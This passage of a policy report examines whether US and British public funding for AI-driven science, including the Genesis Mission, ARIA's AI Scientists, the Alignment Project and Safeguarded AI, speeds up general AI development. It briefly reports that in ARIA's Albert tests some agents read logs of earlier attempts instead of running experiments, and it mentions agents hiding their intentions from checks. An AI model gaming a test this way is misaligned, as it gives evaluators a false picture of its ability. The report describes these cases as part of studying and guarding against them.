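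The department paid chip companies for machines and for research on future chips. One of the machines was Titan, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory switched on in 2012 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. That same year Nvidia received $12.4 million and AMD $12.6 million for research, largely to make processors more energy-efficient. In 2017 six companies, including Nvidia and AMD, shared $258 million over three years under a program called PathForward, and had to cover at least 40% of the total cost.

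Science and AI both use NVLink, a fast connection between chips. In 2014 the department ordered two supercomputers, Summit and Sierra, that relied on it. Nvidia had announced NVLink before it won the order, so the department was an important early customer, not the inventor. Nvidia put NVLink into its first AI server in 2016, and such connections now matter a great deal because large models don't fit on one chip. Some features were developed for AI first and then used in science. Summit's GPUs, for example, had tensor cores, circuits that Nvidia had added for deep learning and that scientists then found uses for.

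The department probably made more difference to AMD. When it chose AMD's chips for the supercomputers Frontier and El Capitan, AMD sold few GPUs to data centres. Each contract was worth about $600 million for the whole machine. El Capitan's chip shares most of its design with the MI300X, which AMD sells to AI companies. Without those orders, AMD might have entered the AI market later, leaving Nvidia with even less competition.

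AI would still have had GPUs without the laboratories. In 2012, the year of Titan, researchers in Toronto used two gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom. Commercial demand has since far exceeded the laboratories' purchases. IFP puts industry's recent investment in new data centres at over $100 billion, and PathForward's $258 million is about a quarter of 1% of that.

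### What Trump ordered

Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI agents and robotic laboratories. The platform will also include scientific foundation models, which are large models trained on data from one field that researchers can adapt to many tasks in that field.

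Suppose a fusion researcher wants to keep a plasma stable for longer. On the finished platform, the researcher could find measurements from several laboratories, adapt a fusion model to them and have an agent propose new magnet settings. The agent would test the settings in a supercomputer simulation, and the researcher would try the best ones in a real machine.

The order's first section sets the aim of "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". The next section defines the mission more narrowly as an effort to apply AI to scientific discovery, and most of the specific duties that follow also concern applications. The Energy Secretary must report every year on the platform, scientific results and partnerships with companies, but not on whether AI itself has advanced. Faster AI development is therefore an official goal, but the order gives no official the job of advancing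 AI beyond the scientific models and agents.

A foundation deciding whether to join the mission should count advances in AI R&D that the government funds on purpose. These aren't strictly spillovers, but they affect the pace of AI in the same way. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that national security and industrial competitiveness, rather than the scientific community, set the mission's priorities. A government with those priorities will tend to see faster AI as a benefit. The order has detailed provisions on classification, export controls and user vetting, but none on the risks of more capable AI.

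### What "self-improving" means in practice

The program's most alarming phrase, "self-improving AI models", comes from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in July 2025. Under the law's text, as reposted by CustomsMobile, the Energy Secretary must have the laboratories work with industry to clean up their scientific data, and must start "seed efforts" towards self-improving models that use it. The law provided $150 million, and according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the work would mainly involve preparing the data.

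The Department of Energy announced that it had given the job to the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which has a $30 million award and is directed by Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory. In a department diagram, one of ModCon's teams is called "AI Self Improvement".

In AI safety, recursive self-improvement usually means AI that designs better AI, which then designs something better still. Sakana's new laboratory has roughly this goal. ModCon (2026) describes a much more modest goal for its software, APEIRON, which is to keep scientific models up to date with new experiments and simulations.

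For example, a model might predict the intensity of the pulses from a scientific instrument. As the instrument changes, the predictions drift away from the measurements. APEIRON detects the drift and triggers more training on recent data. The model improves in the sense that it becomes accurate again. By April 2026 the team had built the software and was working on using it at scale.

Frontier developers have little to gain from this work. They want language models that keep learning after training, but it is hard to teach a large model new things without it losing old skills. Retraining a model of one instrument when its error grows is much easier. If ModCon found a general solution to the harder problem, the spillover could be large, but APEIRON isn't meant to find one.

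### Agents on the laboratories' computers

ModCon's work on agents is closer to AI R&D. One team is building software to coordinate thousands of language models, agents and tools at once. In a test on 2,048 nodes of the Aurora supercomputer, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B processed 1.4 billion tokens (pieces of words) in 35 minutes, or about 670,000 a second.

*ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026) describes what AI agents did at a workshop in April 2026. A researcher typed a one-line request to train a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that students often use. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the training program, logged in to the Polaris supercomputer, transferred the files, submitted the job and wrote a report. The network reached 99.3% accuracy after 14.3 seconds of training, and the whole process took less than two minutes. In a harder test, an agent moved a scientific model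 called MATEY from Frontier to Polaris, fixed six errors and ran the training in 55 minutes.

This is AI engineering, although the first example is a very easy case. Claude Code supplied most of the skill in that test, and ModCon connected it to the laboratories' computers, which have their own accounts, job queues and file systems. The agents confused stalled jobs with running ones, and researchers still needed separate accounts at each facility. A frontier developer doesn't need a connection like ModCon's, since its agents already work on its own machines.

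ModCon asked some of its scientific teams what they most wanted from AI. Seven listed surrogates, which are fast models that imitate slow simulations. Five wanted help with code, and only two with generating hypotheses. The survey was small, but it suggests that laboratory scientists mostly want tools for their own field. A combustion surrogate is such a tool, as AlphaFold is, and would be just as hard to turn into a better language model.

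Frontier developers could train on the tests that ModCon is collecting, as they could on FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. ModCon runs a public leaderboard of scientific tasks and invites funded teams to contribute their own, each with data, a scoring method and a reference solution. Most of these tasks would teach a model physics or chemistry, but a task such as rewriting a simulation to run faster on GPUs would also teach skills that AI R&D needs.

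ModCon also has a safety team, which is building agents that look for vulnerabilities in a scientific model, estimate how uncertain its predictions are and help explain how it works. These checks are useful for a model that helps to run a reactor. It is unclear whether they would catch a general agent that was hiding its intentions, and ModCon doesn't present them as a way to do so.

### Reasoning, chips and data centres

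In March 2026 the department invited teams to apply for funding on 21 topics. At least four could advance AI R&D: scientific reasoning, microelectronics, data centres, and translating scientific code to run on modern supercomputers.

ModCon is developing models that combine text, images and other data to answer scientific questions. Such a project would probably have to discover a new training method to speed up frontier developers, who put far more effort into general reasoning than a few laboratory teams can. Work on scientific reasoning sounds the most worrying because a model that reasons well about physics may also reason well about machine learning, but training on science can make a model narrower, as it did with FutureHouse's ether0.

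The microelectronics work is intended to benefit AI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) states the goal as ultra-efficient chips "for both AI computing and national security". The department would combine AI with data from chip factories and tests to speed up the design of materials, devices and whole systems. The 2025 law also allows researchers to use the cleaned-up data for this purpose, according to AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*. A better chip would help every AI developer, but as with Periodic's materials, it could take many years to get from a laboratory to a factory.

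The data-centre topic could produce benefits sooner. IFP describes it as using AI to reduce the risks of new data-centre technology and of connecting it to the electricity grid. Work that makes computing cheaper, such as improving cooling systems, counts as AI R&D under the definition used here, even though it doesn't involve developing AI models.

A separate topic covers the grid itself, and its target is to make some planning and operating decisions 20 to 100 times faster. If AI companies are waiting for electricity, a grid project that connects a data centre a year earlier could speed up AI more than a project on scientific reasoning. A funder who only looks for the word "AI" in a project's goals could easily miss this effect. But the effect is a poor reason to oppose better grids, since hospitals and factories need electricity too.

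### Who can use the new supercomputers

The department is adding several machines built for AI. It is partnering with AMD on Lux, at Oak Ridge, and with Oracle and Nvidia on Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne. Nvidia has said Equinox will have 10,000 of its Blackwell GPUs and Solstice will have 100,000.

The terms of access matter as much as the number of chips. Usually the department buys a supercomputer and scientists apply for time on it. In October 2025, a department official told Reuters that under the AMD partnership, the companies would provide the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. Under this arrangement, public money pays for only part of the machine, and companies can use some of it for their own purposes.

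This arrangement could speed up AI R&D if a company trains models on its share and couldn't have put the same chips somewhere else. The second condition is harder to meet, because chips that go to Argonne would otherwise have gone to another customer, very likely an AI company. If scientists get half of a machine that would have gone entirely to commercial AI, the partnership takes computing away from AI R&D. It could instead add computing if a site with power and cooling lets a company install chips it had nowhere else to put.

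### A sample of the projects

The department's announcements from autumn 2026 use the term "Super Intelligence", which can mislead readers. Under an executive order of September 2026, federal agencies must use this term for all AI, but the order did not change AI's legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The term therefore covers any AI project, such as one to find better ways of extracting rare earths.

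Most of the first-year projects are small. A Phase I team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to build a research workflow that uses AI and measure whether the AI helps. Phase II teams get $6 million to $15 million over three years. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the first 278 selections, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The largest is a $60 million project to deliver nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. In October the department added 12 Phase II and six Phase I projects, and it puts the total for the year at 297.

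The table sorts ten of the large projects and ModCon's 16 "seed" teams by how their stated goals could lead to better or cheaper AI. The ten projects, which give some idea of the mix, are the $60 million nuclear project and nine that the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes. The seed teams, included for comparison, started work earlier and helped to shape the platform.

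| Route to AI R&D | Ten large projects | 16 seed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Improving general AI models or how developers train them | 0 | 0 |
| Chip design, or code for supercomputers | 1 | 4 |
| Quantum computing | 1 | 1 |
| None that is obvious | 8 | 11 |

The eight large projects in the last row cover nuclear power, fusion, RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare earths, enzymes and particle accelerators. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a virtual copy of its experimental fusion device, and a team at the University of California San Diego will expand the database of RNA structures fivefold. Researchers could one day use the RNA data to train a model that predicts RNA structures, as they used the Protein Data Bank to train AlphaFold. That would be a major advance for biology but would do little to improve language models.

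The chip project among the ten is Fermilab's AXESS, which uses AI to design chips for space, high radiation and extreme cold. AI companies don't need chips for those conditions, but they might be able to use a faster way to design chips. AXESS is one of the four seed teams in that row. The others work on chip design with AI, on what they call an "AlphaFold for microelectronics", and on adapting the department's scientific programs. Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* describes the last of these as shortening the time from a scientific idea to a tested simulation, so any benefit to AI would come from better coding tools.

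The ten projects are larger than most and aren't a random sample. Even a random sample of ten would be too small to rule out much. If a quarter of all the projects worked on general AI, such a sample would include none of them about 6% of the time. The topic on scientific reasoning may well have produced some general AI projects, and small Phase I teams can change direction. Still, both groups lean so heavily towards energy, physics and biology that it would be surprising if most of the money went to AI R&D.

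### How much money there is

Officials and journalists have attached several very different sums to the mission. Some overlap, and some don't refer to money that anyone has awarded.

| Sum | Date | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Over $320 million | December 2025 | Energy Department awards, mainly to build the platform |
| $293.76 million | March 2026 | Expected funding for the 21 topics |
| $159 million | October 2026 | Awards to the 12 new Phase II teams |
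| Over $5 billion | July 2026 | Commitments from more than 15 agencies |
| $1.2 billion | 2027 budget request | A new AI and quantum office, which both chambers rejected |
| $467.8 million | November 2026 | Ceiling in a Senate draft, not yet law |
| $2.5 billion | November 2026 | Company pledges of computing, AI tools and model access |

According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), the first sum funds four things: a shared computing environment called the American Science Cloud, ModCon, 14 projects on robotics and automation, and 37 awards for preparing data and refining scientific models. ModCon's $30 million is less than a tenth of the total.

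The October awards appear to come from the March call, so adding the two sums would count the same money twice. The selected projects may still cost more than the call offered. The 12 new Phase II projects and the nuclear project come to $219 million. If all the others are Phase I projects, they would add between $140 million and $210 million, for a total of about $360 million to $430 million. The department may plan to pay part of this from later budgets. It can also withdraw an offer during negotiations, so some selected projects may not be funded.

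The $5 billion is the least informative figure, because the White House counts research awards, future funding opportunities, datasets and the use of research facilities in it, and doesn't break it down by agency or separate new money from old. IFP reports that most of the Energy Department's own Genesis money comes from its regular annual budget, and that some of it pays for work its Office of Science was already funding. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, the president's science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

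Relabelling a laboratory's existing AI work, such as plasma research, as part of Genesis doesn't change how fast AI advances. Moving money to Genesis from other research, however, pays for AI work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, claims that the department cut some research programs by about a third in 2026 to pay for Genesis, even though Congress had kept the Office of Science's budget fairly steady. The company has an interest in dramatic news about grants, and *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang 2026) says that Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, has disputed reports of this kind. If the claim is right, the mission has cost other fields of science more than its budget suggests, and has added more AI research than relabelling alone would.

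### What the companies give and receive

In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The total reached $2.5 billion by late November, about four times the combined value of the department's December 2025 awards and its March call.

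The comparison overstates what the companies are giving, because a credit costs the giver less than its face value. Suppose OpenAI values its $200 million in credits at the prices it charges customers, and running the models costs 40% of that. The gift then costs OpenAI $80 million, or less if some credits go unused. Scientists who learn to work with one company's model may also become paying customers when their credits run out.

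In return, members of the mission's consortium can access the department's data, expertise and infrastructure, as IFP describes. They can also join funded teams. Companies made up 157 of the 342 institutions in the July selections, more than any other group. The rules favour company participation, since a Phase II team must include both a company and a national laboratory or scientific facility. Inside Government Contracts (2026) reports that a company must pay at least 20% of the cost of its research, or 50% if it is demonstrating a product. Products based on inventions from the awards must be made substantially in the United States unless the department grants a waiver.

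The department's most distinctive offering is its data. Trump's order calls the federal scientific datasets the largest such collection in the world, and no one else has data from eight decades of nuclear research or from so many particle accelerators. With access to them, a frontier developer could build a model with far more knowledge of physics and materials science. That would help the company sell to scientists and engineers, but this knowledge doesn't make a model much better at writing training software.

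Records of how scientists use the models could be more valuable for AI R&D. An expert's week of corrections to an agent's plan shows where the agent's judgement fails. A developer could use thousands of such records to train agents to plan long projects better, in machine learning as well as physics. Whether it may do so depends on the agreements. Trump ordered the department to set rules for data use, model sharing and intellectual property, and ModCon has a team working on standard agreements. A funder that wanted less spillover could ask for a rule that bars companies from training general models on what scientists do on the platform.

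The pledges may also slow AI R&D very slightly by taking up chips, but the companies probably chose amounts that they wouldn't miss.

Some people will also move between the laboratories and frontier developers. Trump's order provides for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships that place people at the laboratories and train them to use AI in science. Frontier developers can hire them afterwards, just as they can hire the chemists that a foundation trains.

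### Fewer goals, or more money

IFP supports the mission but thinks it has too many goals. The Manhattan Project had one, while Genesis began with 26 challenges and a general platform for scientists. IFP wants the department to decide whether to prioritize the challenges or the platform, choose a few measurable outcomes, and concentrate on what only the government can do. In IFP's view, this includes basic science, classified research, national coordination of the grid, and data from large scientific instruments.

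IFP is more doubtful about new AI models, autonomous laboratories and AI computing, because companies lead or are quickly catching up in each. It also wants federally funded scientists to benefit from the partnerships and warns against simply handing money, data or expertise to industry.

IFP's argument is about value for money, but its advice would also reduce the mission's effect on AI R&D, because data on nuclear materials or groundwater flow has few uses outside its field, while general agents and AI supercomputers have many. IFP also says that if the department does build new models, it could add value by releasing them openly. That would let frontier developers study the methods, which could speed up AI R&D. The risk is small for a specialised model, and openness is much of what makes such a model useful to scientists.

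The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another think tank, favours priorities that would help AI more. FAI's *A Response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* lists materials for energy and computing among the most urgent uses for the self-improving models. It also recommends building scientific models from general language models, which would tie the laboratories more closely to the companies that make the general models.

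Gil answers doubts about the mission by saying that it needs more money. In February 2026, Gil described the mission's goal as an "internet of science" that would connect technology companies, universities and the laboratories (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026). In November, when the platform was running and the consortium had about 70 organisations, Gil said that funding still limited what the mission could achieve. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), Gil calls the mission a decade-long project that can't reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. Gil also says that a huge amount of work remains to get the department's data into a form that AI can use.

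Both chambers of Congress have turned down the $1.2 billion office, though the Senate draft would allow about 39% of that sum for Genesis work across three existing offices. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

The effect on AI R&D could depend more on what Congress leaves out than on total funding. The rejected office would have paid for new AI supercomputers, among other things, and a frontier developer could use these more easily than any other part of the mission. Cleaning up old nuclear records or mapping mineral deposits would do far less for AI, even with the same budget.

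## British funding for AI scientists and for alignment research

Britain funds general research agents and AI safety research through separate programs. ARIA funds both kinds of work through its AI Scientists program and a safety program called Safeguarded AI. It also contributes to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The programs have different terms, so comparing them can show what a government asks for when it funds each kind of research.

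### What ARIA required of AI scientists

In October 2025 ARIA invited proposals from teams that already had a working AI scientist. ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* (2025) offered up to £3 million for five or six projects, each limited to nine months and £500,000. According to ARIA's *AI Scientists*, the call drew 245 applications, more than any earlier ARIA call. ARIA doubled the budget to £6 million and chose 12 projects, about one application in 20.

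Each system had to propose a hypothesis, design experiments, test the hypothesis in a laboratory, interpret the results and write a report. People could help, even by carrying out parts of the experiments, but the report had to state what they did. Each team also had to set one problem that it expected its system to solve and one that the system might well fail. For example, a system might first improve the recipe for a known solar-cell film and then search for a better material. ARIA agreed to pay for a fair account of the work even if the experiments failed, so teams had less reason to exaggerate.

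ARIA didn't intend the call to pay for building agents, though it accepted some tuning for the harder problem. A system could be a scaffold around a commercial model such as Claude. But ARIA said in the call that it might later fund the development of AI scientists, so the £6 million could lead to spending with more direct spillover.

One applicant asked about a system that would train models on medical images, with laboratory work as an optional later step. ARIA replied that the AI scientist had to work with a laboratory. ARIA wanted systems that work across biology, chemistry and physical science. Sakana's AI Scientist, which did machine-learning research entirely on computers, wouldn't have qualified.

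ARIA says it focuses on laboratories because AI now produces hypotheses faster than anyone can test them. The rule also limited spillover by keeping the money away from agents doing AI R&D, though ARIA didn't present it as a way to do that. It excluded most alignment research too, because alignment experiments also run on computers.

### Hermes and the Cancer AI Scientist

The 12 projects include one from Edison Scientific and University College London, on why cells' recycling compartments fail with age, and one from Lila Sciences. Lila's award can't exceed £500,000, about 0.1% of what the company has raised from investors, so it is unlikely to change how fast Lila develops its AI.

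The project with the most worrying title is "Hermes: A Self-Improving AI Scientist to Discover and Refine DNA Delivery". Cultivarium, a nonprofit laboratory, is developing Hermes to help scientists work with unfamiliar microbes. To engineer a microbe, scientists first have to get new DNA into it. One way is electroporation, which uses pulses of electricity to open small holes in the cell. According to Asimov Press' *Solving the Electroporation Bottleneck*, the method has dozens of settings with many millions of possible combinations, and it's often unclear which combination will work.

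Before ARIA's grants began, Cultivarium had automated part of this search. *Active learning guides automated discovery of DNA delivery via electroporation* describes a platform that uses active learning, in which software uses earlier results to choose the next experiments. Suppose the platform tries 96 settings on a new microbe, and the few cells that take up the DNA all received a medium voltage. The next batch would mostly use voltages near that one, plus a few others in case one works better.

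Hermes adds a language model. *Henry Lee*, a MultimodalAI'26 conference abstract by Cultivarium's chief executive, describes Hermes as a harness that helps scientists search existing knowledge, generate hypotheses and run analyses over repeated rounds of experiments. So "self-improving" probably means that each round of results makes the next round better. Lee doesn't describe Hermes as redesigning its own code or training a new language model. Like the "self-improving" models at the US national laboratories, Hermes seems to have little to do with recursive self-improvement.

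The Cancer AI Scientist at the University of Oxford looks for cancer vaccines, which teach the immune system to attack tumours. Developing one can take 10 to 15 years, partly because different teams propose the targets, run the tests and analyse the data. The Oxford team wants to combine these steps in automated research pods. An AI model of how immune cells recognise tumours suggests a target, laboratory machines test whether immune cells respond to it, and the system uses the result to choose or refine the next target.

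The project also relies on other public money. The BBC's *AI supercomputer to help cancer vaccine research* reports that the Oxford team received 10,000 hours on Dawn, one of Britain's most powerful AI supercomputers. In June 2026 the Medical Research Council added funding for equipment to make experimental vaccines and for checking the AI's predictions in patient samples, according to *Cancer vaccines using AI gets research funding*. Lennard Lee, who leads the project, said then that it had shown that Britain has its own world-class AI systems. That praise was premature, because the new money was for finding out whether the AI's targets produce a strong immune response.

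Projects that started on time in January 2026 should have finished by about October. As of 21 November, ARIA's list of updates included no final reports from them, so it isn't yet clear how many systems solved even their easier problem.

### ARIA's own agent

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports results from Albert, an agent scaffold that ARIA's own staff built. Albert divides research among five roles. The Explorer makes the first observations, the Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, the Director picks an experiment, the Technician carries it out, and the Chronicler condenses the records when they get too long.

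The team put Albert in five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth, so that the language model couldn't rely on remembered answers. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found only two of those, but every law in a world about cause and effect. Neither model found more than three laws in ecology, physics or genetics. The scores are somewhat inflated, because ARIA counted the best of three attempts and didn't penalise wrong laws. Newer models did much better than older ones, and this finding is more reliable because ARIA scored them all the same way.

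A second test asked Albert to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, and deducted points for each experiment. In the simplest version, the language model used the instruments directly. Other versions let it write its own programs, remember strategies from earlier attempts, or both. These additions helped little, and the model sometimes spent a long time debugging its own code. Most of Albert's ability therefore seems to come from the language model, and frontier developers would gain little from the scaffold.

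Albert's worlds could be more useful to developers as training tasks. ARIA keeps their details secret so that they don't end up in training data, much as FutureHouse held back part of LAB-Bench. The secrecy is mainly meant to protect the test, but it also removes one way the project could speed up AI itself. ARIA also had to protect the test from Albert, because in early runs some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. The team then isolated each run.

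### The national strategy and OpenBind

The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy*, published in November 2025, will direct up to £137 million to AI for science, about 7% of the £2 billion the government is investing in its wider AI plan between 2026 and 2030. techUK's *UK government launches AI for Science Strategy* lists five priorities: advanced materials, fusion energy, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies. The first mission is to be able, by 2030, to develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days.

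The strategy also supports general research agents. Its first objective, quoted in a chemistry blog post, *This could be interesting…* (2025), is to develop "frontier capability in AI-driven science". The quoted text lists autonomous laboratories and companies that make general-purpose AI science tools as a crucial area for building British capacity. So the government wants more of what ARIA is testing, and wants it built in Britain. Funding such companies would have more spillover than funding fusion data, but it is unclear how much money they will get.

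OpenBind, the dataset project in the drug mission, is at the other end of the range. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular part of a protein, and a model that predicts which molecules will attach needs many known examples. OpenBind will produce them at Diamond Light Source, Britain's national synchrotron, which makes X-rays intense enough to show where a small molecule sits on a protein. DIGIT reports that the consortium plans to collect 20 times as much of this data as scientists have gathered in the past 50 years. The government expects people to train new drug-discovery models on it.

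The project will receive up to £8 million. The UK government's *UK to become world leader in drug discovery* names Charlotte Deane, Frank von Delft and the Nobel laureate David Baker as the project's leaders, and attributes the money to the government's Sovereign AI Unit. The government announced the project at London Tech Week, before the strategy came out, so not all of the strategy's projects are new.

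OpenBind resembles the Protein Data Bank, so its spillover should be similarly small. If it succeeds, it could lead to a much better model of how drugs attach to proteins, but that would do almost nothing to improve language models.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners brought the total to £27 million, and that AISI chose 60 projects from over 800 applications. That is about £450,000 per project, close to the £500,000 average of ARIA's AI Scientists program.

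Some of the £27 million comes from private and foreign sources, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Canadian and Australian government bodies, and ARIA. Recipients can also get computing, which DIGIT put at up to £5 million in cloud credits when the project launched. Private funders may invest in recipients that want to start companies, and AISI can provide a researcher to discuss ideas with.

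One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design. Despite its name, it isn't meant to run a laboratory as an AI scientist would. One part of the system tracks where information came from and how far to trust it. A proposer suggests hypotheses, and a checker tests them. These two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone or pursue a hidden goal.

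Economists at Yale and MIT are using another grant to study rules and incentives for AI systems. One of their questions is what an AI should remember and what it should deliberately forget, an option that doesn't exist with people.

A third grant could speed up AI R&D. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli's method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict the result and steer training away from misaligned solutions. But the project will also test whether a change to the model's attention layers makes training faster and the model better. If it does, any developer could use the change, whether or not the safety part works. A grant for alignment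 can therefore advance AI capabilities, as a grant for chemistry can.

The UK government argued at the launch that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. More adoption would bring AI developers more revenue, and they would spend some of it on AI R&D.

People do most of this research, as far as AISI's descriptions show. The project funds mathematicians, economists, cognitive scientists and others, and doesn't require AI to do any of the work. Recipients can get credits for commercial models, so some probably use coding agents, but AISI gives no figures. The AI Scientists call, by contrast, required an AI to do most of the research, and any human contribution had to be declared.

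AISI first said it would open another round in summer 2026. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is the largest of these programs, with £59 million, and runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. *Safeguarded AI*, the plan that program director Ammann published in May 2026, describes the original aim as using powerful AI in critical systems under mathematical guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" to enforce them.

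An AI that designed software to balance an electricity grid, for example, would have to supply a proof that, in a mathematical model of the grid, the chance of a blackout stays below an agreed limit. The gatekeeper would let the software run only after checking the proof. ARIA hoped that a few demonstrations would help persuade governments to require gatekeepers for all powerful AI.

The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, AI systems trained to use those tools, and applications. For the second part, ARIA sought a single team to lead an £18 million machine-learning effort (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025). It cancelled the call for applications later in 2025, shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explains that frontier models had improved faster than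 expected. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable because many of the abilities it would develop were likely to arrive soon "by default".

Public funders rarely judge so directly what their money would add. This one had £18 million for machine learning and decided that companies would soon provide much of what it wanted to buy. The decision concerned one specialised use of AI, and Dalrymple's judgement was a forecast rather than a measurement. Still, it fits the view that public money on this scale does little to advance abilities that frontier developers are already pursuing.

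ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It also dropped a planned second phase of applications in areas such as energy, and now prioritises cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, which had disproved its assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

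The program now pays for an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents work at once to write software and prove it correct. Dalrymple has in mind software such as a firewall for a power station. People write a specification, such as "no message from an unapproved sender reaches the controls". The agents write the firewall and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small, trusted program checks every step of the proof. Ordinary testing might try a million messages, but the proof covers every message the mathematical model allows.

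People still have to get the specification and the model right, even though they don't have to trust the agents that wrote the proof. If they forget that an attacker could steal an approved sender's password, the power station can be unsafe even when the proof is correct. Part of the program therefore aims to help people write and check specifications. Ammann also concedes that the agents' usefulness still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

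The toolkit could speed up AI R&D, and Dalrymple welcomes that. Frontier developers want difficult new training tasks, and the proof checker provides a reward that is much harder to cheat than software tests. ARIA will release the toolkit openly so that developers can use it to improve their models' formal reasoning. Dalrymple calls this a win-win because models that are better at proofs make the tools more useful.

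It could benefit safety on balance, since verified software protects against attacks by both AI and people. But a developer can use the same training to make a model better at programming in general, including for AI R&D. The effect may be small because developers already train models on formal proofs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which Ammann cites, learned to write them through reinforcement learning. ARIA could add harder and more practical tasks, such as a complete firewall.

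### Comparing the two sides

| | AI Scientists | Alignment Project | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | £6 million | £27 million, not all public or British | £59 million |
| What recipients deliver | Laboratory experiments on two problems, and a report on what the AI and the people did | Alignment research, under plans that AISI helped to refine | Open-source tools and verified software |
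| Who could reuse the results | ARIA and government, for non-commercial purposes; others if the teams publish | Probably anyone, since many recipients are academics who publish | Anyone, for the tools; some applications may be proprietary |

The two safety programs total £86 million, about 14 times the budget for AI Scientists, but this overstates the difference because the programs run for different lengths of time. Safeguarded AI spends about £17 million a year on average, while AI Scientists' £6 million over nine months is a rate of £8 million a year. The strategy's £137 million is larger than both safety programs combined, although much of it should go to specialised science such as OpenBind. The categories also overlap, because ARIA includes AI safety in the £10 million a year it spends on AI-enabled science.

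The terms for reuse are the opposite of what a funder worried about spillover might choose. In the AI Scientists program, ARIA's licence covers the reports and results but not the AI systems, so a company such as Edison or Lila keeps any improvement it makes to its agent. That slows the spread of new methods, though the company can still build on them. The safety programs share much more, which makes sense because outsiders have little reason to trust a proof checker they can't inspect, and alignment methods do no good if developers can't adopt them. But this openness also makes it easier for a frontier developer to train on the results of Safeguarded AI than on those of AI Scientists.

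Neither ARIA nor AISI has reported using any of the 12 AI scientists for safety research. Safeguarded AI relies instead on general agents that write software. As an example of what these agents can do, Ammann cites Claude Opus 4.6, which rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job estimated to take a person 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA chose its AI scientists largely for their ability to do laboratory experiments, which doesn't help to prove that a firewall is secure. Their software for reading papers and analysing data could be useful to alignment researchers, but a general coding agent can already do much of that.

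## How much of the spending reaches AI research

The table below compares the six cases channel by channel. "Shown" means there is a documented example of the program's work, or the money it attracted, contributing to AI R&D. "Plausible" means a route exists but nobody has documented its use. "Absent" means there is no sign of a link and little reason to expect one soon.

| Case | Methods | Tools | Hardware | People | Data and training tasks | Money |
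|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and materials models | Plausible | Plausible | Absent | Plausible | Absent | Plausible |
| AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist | Shown | Shown | Shown | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| FutureHouse and Edison | Plausible | Plausible | Absent | Plausible | Plausible | Shown |
| Periodic Labs and Lila | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
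| US national laboratories | Plausible | Plausible | Shown | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| British public funding | Plausible | Plausible | Absent | Plausible | Plausible | Absent |

Only five of the 36 links count as shown, and three come mainly from AlphaEvolve, which Google paid for. The other two trace back to public or charitable money. The chip in the El Capitan supercomputer shares most of its design with one AMD sells to AI companies. Donors paid for FutureHouse's early work, and investors then backed Edison, which is trying to improve the language models its agents use. Both links came from a purchase or an investment rather than a scientific discovery.

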